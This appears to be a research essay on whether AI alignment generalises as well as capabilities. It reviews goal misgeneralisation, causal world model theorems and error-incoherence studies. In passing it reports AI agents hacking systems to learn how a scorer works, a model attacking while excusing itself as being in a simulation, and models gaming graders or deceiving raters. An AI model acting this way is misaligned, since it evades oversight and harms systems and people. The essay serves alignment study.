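Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, reality "hits back" at them, and training adjusts whatever produced them. But many different goals are self-consistent, and nothing in the world singles out the one the developers intended. If a wrong goal produces the right behaviour throughout training, training doesn't correct it. Yudkowsky concludes that once a system's capabilities begin to carry over to new situations, they carry over further than its alignment, the match between its goals and its developers' intentions. Nate Soares makes the same claim in *A central AI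 alignment problem* and considers it one of the most central technical challenges of alignment.

Training can correct a goal as well as a belief if it includes the right situations. For example, moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made a large difference. The claim that false beliefs fade while wrong goals stay is therefore too simple as a claim about training alone, but it is stronger as a claim about what a system corrects for itself. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, gives the hypothetical example of a model that learned a false rule in training: the answer to a problem with logarithms almost always starts with the digit 2. When the model later uses this rule to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, so the model looks for the mistake and stops trusting the rule. If flawed training had instead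 given the model a desire to make people depend on it, the model might notice the desire, but it would judge it by the goals it already has, which might give it no reason to change.

So a false belief can make an agent fail by its own standards, while a wrong goal makes it fail only by someone else's. The essay describes the same pattern in people. Adrenaline helps a person who meets a tiger but not one who is taking a maths test, and people who know this try to stay calm in the test. People know that condoms prevent pregnancy and use them for that reason, although natural selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to children. This is in effect an information test, and it shows that the desire doesn't depend on a false belief about what sex leads to. But it is only one case, and it differs from that of language models because developers can tell a model what they want, whereas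 nobody could tell early humans what natural selection favoured.

According to the essay, mistakes in the training setup also harm capabilities less than they harm goals. If developers meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn a lot about the world. Almost any difficult task teaches a model to think more clearly, but a model learns to share human values only from training carefully designed for that purpose.

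### What a robust agent has to know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a mathematical version of the claim that false beliefs fade as AI systems grow more capable. Roughly, any agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. A causal model describes what affects what, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of a change.

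In their setting, an agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes a decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment. The agent's regret, δ, is the difference between the average utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant. A mixture carries out different interventions with chosen probabilities. The theorem comes in an exact and an approximate version:

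- If the agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies contain an approximate model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the reward is at the sign with probability *x* and at the lever otherwise, and the agent cannot see where it is. An experimenter announces that they will leave the reward alone with probability *m* and otherwise put it at the sign. The chances of finding the reward are now:

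- (1 − *m*) + *m* × *x* at the sign;
- *m* × (1 − *x*) at the lever.

They are equal when *m* = 1 / (2 × (1 − *x*)). An agent that switches to the lever once *m* passes 0.625 is acting as if *x* were 0.2, and if the agent always chooses optimally, *x* really is 0.2. An agent that wrongly put *x* at 0.3 would keep choosing the sign until *m* reached 0.714. Just before switching, it would be giving up 0.14 in expected reward. An observer who knows that the agent never loses that much can therefore rule out such a large error. (The observer also has to know what the agent values. Agent B's switching point would reflect its preference for rewards at the sign as well as its beliefs.)

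Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any utility function over the same variables. Accurate beliefs are therefore as useful for pursuing a wrong goal as the right one, which supports the claim that wrong goals stay as AI systems grow more capable.

### False beliefs that the theorem allows

The theorem measures success by the agent's own utility and covers only the variables that affect that utility. An agent that cares only about passing a test could stay wrong forever about whether its methods hurt bystanders, because the harm doesn't change its result. Even a variable that does affect utility may not affect the best decision. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes another variable's spread but not its average. An agent that maximises average utility doesn't need to know about it.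 Such cases require very specific numbers, and the theorem excludes them by covering only "almost all" environments.

The agent must also do well under every mixture of interventions on every variable, which is a demanding requirement for a real system. The CoinRun agent could handle new layouts but not moved coins. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles only some of these changes to have learned part of the causal model. A false belief can remain if it matters only under changes the agent can't handle, and a developer may not know which changes those are.

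The theorem allows the agent to know which intervention has taken place, and this condition matters most for outdated beliefs. An agent could understand how moving the reward affects the outcome of each action and still go to the sign because nobody told it about the move. It would be wrong about its current situation despite knowing how the world works. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to unannounced changes is harder, so an agent that manages it needs at least as much causal knowledge. But an agent that relies on being told about changes can meet the theorem's conditions and still hold an outdated belief in practice. Mythos 5 had a similar problem, even though it knew what its package would do on the real internet.

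The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. A program that learns to predict labels from features, such as diseases from symptoms, may be unable to tell whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, even with unlimited data. Richens and Everitt prove that it can't adapt to all changes without knowing this. CoinRun's original training levels were ambiguous too, and would remain so for a larger network. Knowledge from elsewhere could help, though, since language models are trained on text about many games in which players collect coins.

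Finally, the proofs assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This excludes most tasks in which an agent moves around and acts on things. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without the assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that drops it, judging by the words "even under mediation" in that paper's title. *General agents contain world models* (2025) belongs to the same line of research.

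### Three meanings of "more capable"

A system can become more capable by drawing better conclusions from the evidence it has, getting better at finding evidence, or receiving more evidence about the results of its actions. Each of these improvements removes different false beliefs.

| False belief | Better inference | Better exploration | Better feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is still the one in which the training data end | helps | helps | helps |
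| An option is bad, after a few unlucky tries | doesn't help | helps | helps |
| Any departure from the usual policy leads to ruin (the dogmatic prior) | doesn't help | would help, but the agent refuses to explore | helps only if someone else makes the agent depart from the policy |
| The scorer reads transcripts, when submitting an answer ends the run | helps little | helps, but may cost the agent its run | helps |
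| The target is simulated, when the agent needs this to be true to continue | may make things worse | helps little | helps sometimes |

Better inference helps only when the agent already has relevant evidence. The greedy agent that gave up on the better of two options had analysed its few results correctly, so a more intelligent agent could not have analysed them better. Mythos 5, however, had plenty of evidence. A model that reasons better could recognise more of it, but it could also produce better excuses, such as the hypothesis of an elaborate simulation, which takes some intelligence to invent.

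As an agent gets more skilled, it gives up less utility when it explores. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the lever works, and trying it lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. Trying it is worthwhile only if finding that the lever works would gain the agent more than 50. If the agent finds a way to try the lever that lowers its utility by only 0.05, a gain of more than 5 is enough. So a more capable agent will find it worthwhile to test more of its beliefs. But it still has no reason to test a belief it considers certain, or one that makes no difference to its own utility.

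An agent can also do harm while finding out the truth. A developer who waits for a capable agent to correct its own false belief also lets the agent choose how to do it. More skilled agents than those that attacked Hugging Face might have learned sooner how the scorer worked, but they might have done so by breaking into more systems.

Feedback depends mostly on the developers, so it doesn't automatically improve when a model does. OpenAI's agents would have needed only one or two reported scores to correct their false beliefs. But developers often have good reasons to withhold such information. A model can cheat more easily if it knows exactly what a scorer checks, and developers can't test how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching if it knows about the test. Some false beliefs may therefore last because developers want them to.

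### Goals that refer to facts

The other half of the claim, that wrong goals stay, assumes that learning more about the world doesn't improve a goal. That assumption is false if the goal refers to a fact about the world, as in the version of Alice's scheduling system that aims at whatever she prefers. In the earlier notation, its utility *u*(*s*,*a*) depends on the state *s*, which includes Alice's preferences. The system therefore has a reason to learn them, and it will serve her better as it does.

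But knowledge only helps the system achieve what its goal refers to. If the system aims at plans that Alice will rate highly, it gets better at predicting her ratings, including her mistakes. Yudkowsky warns that human raters make systematic errors, so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts those errors.

The difference can be small at first and grow as the system becomes more powerful. Suppose one plan in twenty is bad for Alice but looks better to her than any good plan. A system that considers only one plan picks a bad one 5 percent of the time. If it considers ten independent plans and picks the one she would rate highest, it picks a bad one 40 percent of the time. With a hundred plans, it does so 99 percent of the time. This can happen even if the system predicts her ratings perfectly. A system that aimed at her actual preferences could use the same knowledge of her mistakes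 to avoid misleading her.

A developer might therefore try to give a system the goal of wanting whatever its trainers want it to want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies that developers must first instil this desire, and cleanly enough that it wins out over the system's other desires. That is fair, but it also narrows the developers' task to instilling one goal. If they succeed, much of the remaining error consists of false beliefs about what the trainers want, which a more capable system is better at correcting. Whether a wrong goal stays therefore depends on whether it refers to the right fact and whether the system can learn that fact.

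### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge argues against the usual view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model whose answers it scores. Millidge finds this plausible because reward models work well even though they are often small additions to a much larger model and developers put little effort into them. He also argues that judging whether a situation would be good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. He adds that people write about their values constantly, so a language model learns those values along with everything else.

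He also thinks uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, and will usually do fine. It has no such simple rule for reaching a particular outcome in an unpredictable world. Young children also know what they want well before they are good at getting it.

These points support the idea that capable systems will have accurate beliefs about human values, but they are weaker evidence that the systems will act on those values. The example of children suggests a difficulty, because what a child knows it wants may differ from what its parents want. Millidge acknowledges some of this gap. He doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the parts of a system that act without planning, and he warns that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model could exploit the reward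 model's mistakes.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main danger is that the goals that score best in training differ from the goals the supervisors meant to teach, not that an AI system will misunderstand what its supervisors want. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training will favour an agreeable model over a sincere one, even if the sincere model understands the raters perfectly.

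Commenters on *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* disagree about how much feedback a goal can get. One argues that alignment "hits back" too, because developers also train models on data about human preferences. Another replies that only the training loss hits back, and that it doesn't capture what people want, since a model can also raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. A further objection is that developers rely on human judgement to notice faults in a training signal, so they may never fix the ones people can't see. A more optimistic commenter thinks people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably object to being killed.

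Training on preferences corrects some wrong goals, those that lead to behaviour raters can recognise as bad, but this correction stops when people stop supervising. An agent can still notice failures caused by its false beliefs even when no one is supervising it.

### Goals that outlast further training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tested whether agents keep an old goal after training on a new one. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

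The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal, even those the second didn't share. When the goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

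This result fits persistent goals and persistent false beliefs equally well. The second-stage mazes contained only the new goal object, so an agent that had learned to expect a reward from red crosses never met another one in training and never found out that they no longer gave a reward. The researchers also trained agents in mazes with an extra, unrewarded object. When that object resembles the old goal, it supplies some of the missing evidence, so comparing these agents with the others could help separate the two explanations. The study doesn't show how persistence changes with capability, because the researchers varied the agents' training history and not their size or skill.

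### Errors in larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, varied model size. To find out whether models' errors are consistent or erratic, they generally ran each question at least 30 times and split the total error into squared bias (the consistent part) and variance (the erratic part). They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence".

The split is easy to calculate for one of their measures, which they used for programming tasks. If a model passes a certain software test with probability *p*, then:

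- the total error is 1 − *p*;
- the squared bias is (1 − *p*)²;
- the variance is *p* × (1 − *p*).

Variance's share is therefore *p*, so on a single test it rises whenever the model improves. The model's errors are mostly consistent when it passes 10 percent of the time and mostly erratic when it passes 90 percent of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a different measure, under which the share doesn't have to follow the success rate so closely.

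Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The models' errors were more erratic when they reasoned for longer. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

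But a stable false belief and a stable wrong goal both count as bias, so we can't tell from a fall in bias which of them has faded. Hägele and colleagues instead divide bias into how far the model's behaviour departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They worry that when the objective is badly chosen, the second part will come to dominate, because greater capability will drive the first part and the variance towards zero. This resembles the claim that wrong goals stay, but they didn't test their prediction, because they believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind.

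Their worry also assumes that misgeneralized goals shrink with capability. The CoinRun agent's error belongs to the first part, because its training objective, getting the coin, was exactly what the researchers intended. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect that error to shrink, and the tasks Hägele and colleagues used weren't designed to produce it.

The incidents of summer 2026 fit the prediction of erratic failure rather poorly. Mythos 5 began its attack in 83 percent of the replays of one transcript. If holding back is the right answer, then by the same calculation 83 percent of the error is bias. But Anthropic chose that transcript because the model had misbehaved in it, so the figure is weak evidence about failures in general.

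Better inference may not reduce errors overall. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which models performed worse when they reasoned for longer. In their own experiments, setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, in most models, made errors slightly less erratic. The effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in how long the same model reasoned across attempts at the same question.

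### Training for alignment at a distance

If alignment generalises further than capability, its effects should persist in situations unlike the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports some early results against this. OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions behaved differently in tests close to the training data, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar to it. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or worked as an agent, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.

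The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to instil good goals this way, but it isn't evidence that wrong goals stay, because the effect of the misaligned documents faded too. The result covers one training method, and OpenAI remains hopeful about other versions of that method.

Comparing successive models doesn't answer the question either. During o3's reinforcement learning, its behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. That would make a false belief about the grader more harmful, but it doesn't show whether such a belief becomes easier to correct. The Claude models in Anthropic's July report behaved differently from one another, but Anthropic says this was not a controlled comparison.

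Researchers could test this directly by training both faults into models of several sizes. They could train some copies on documents that falsely state that the sign still marks the reward, and train others to follow the sign for its own sake. They could use information and devaluation tests to check that each copy had the intended fault, then give every copy the same evidence that the reward had moved. If the usual expectation is right, larger models with the false belief should switch to the lever more readily than smaller ones, while models with the wrong goal should keep following the sign at every size. None of the studies above makes this comparison. Researchers would also have to vary the models' reasoning, their freedom to explore and the feedback they receive separately, since a larger model may improve in only some of these respects.
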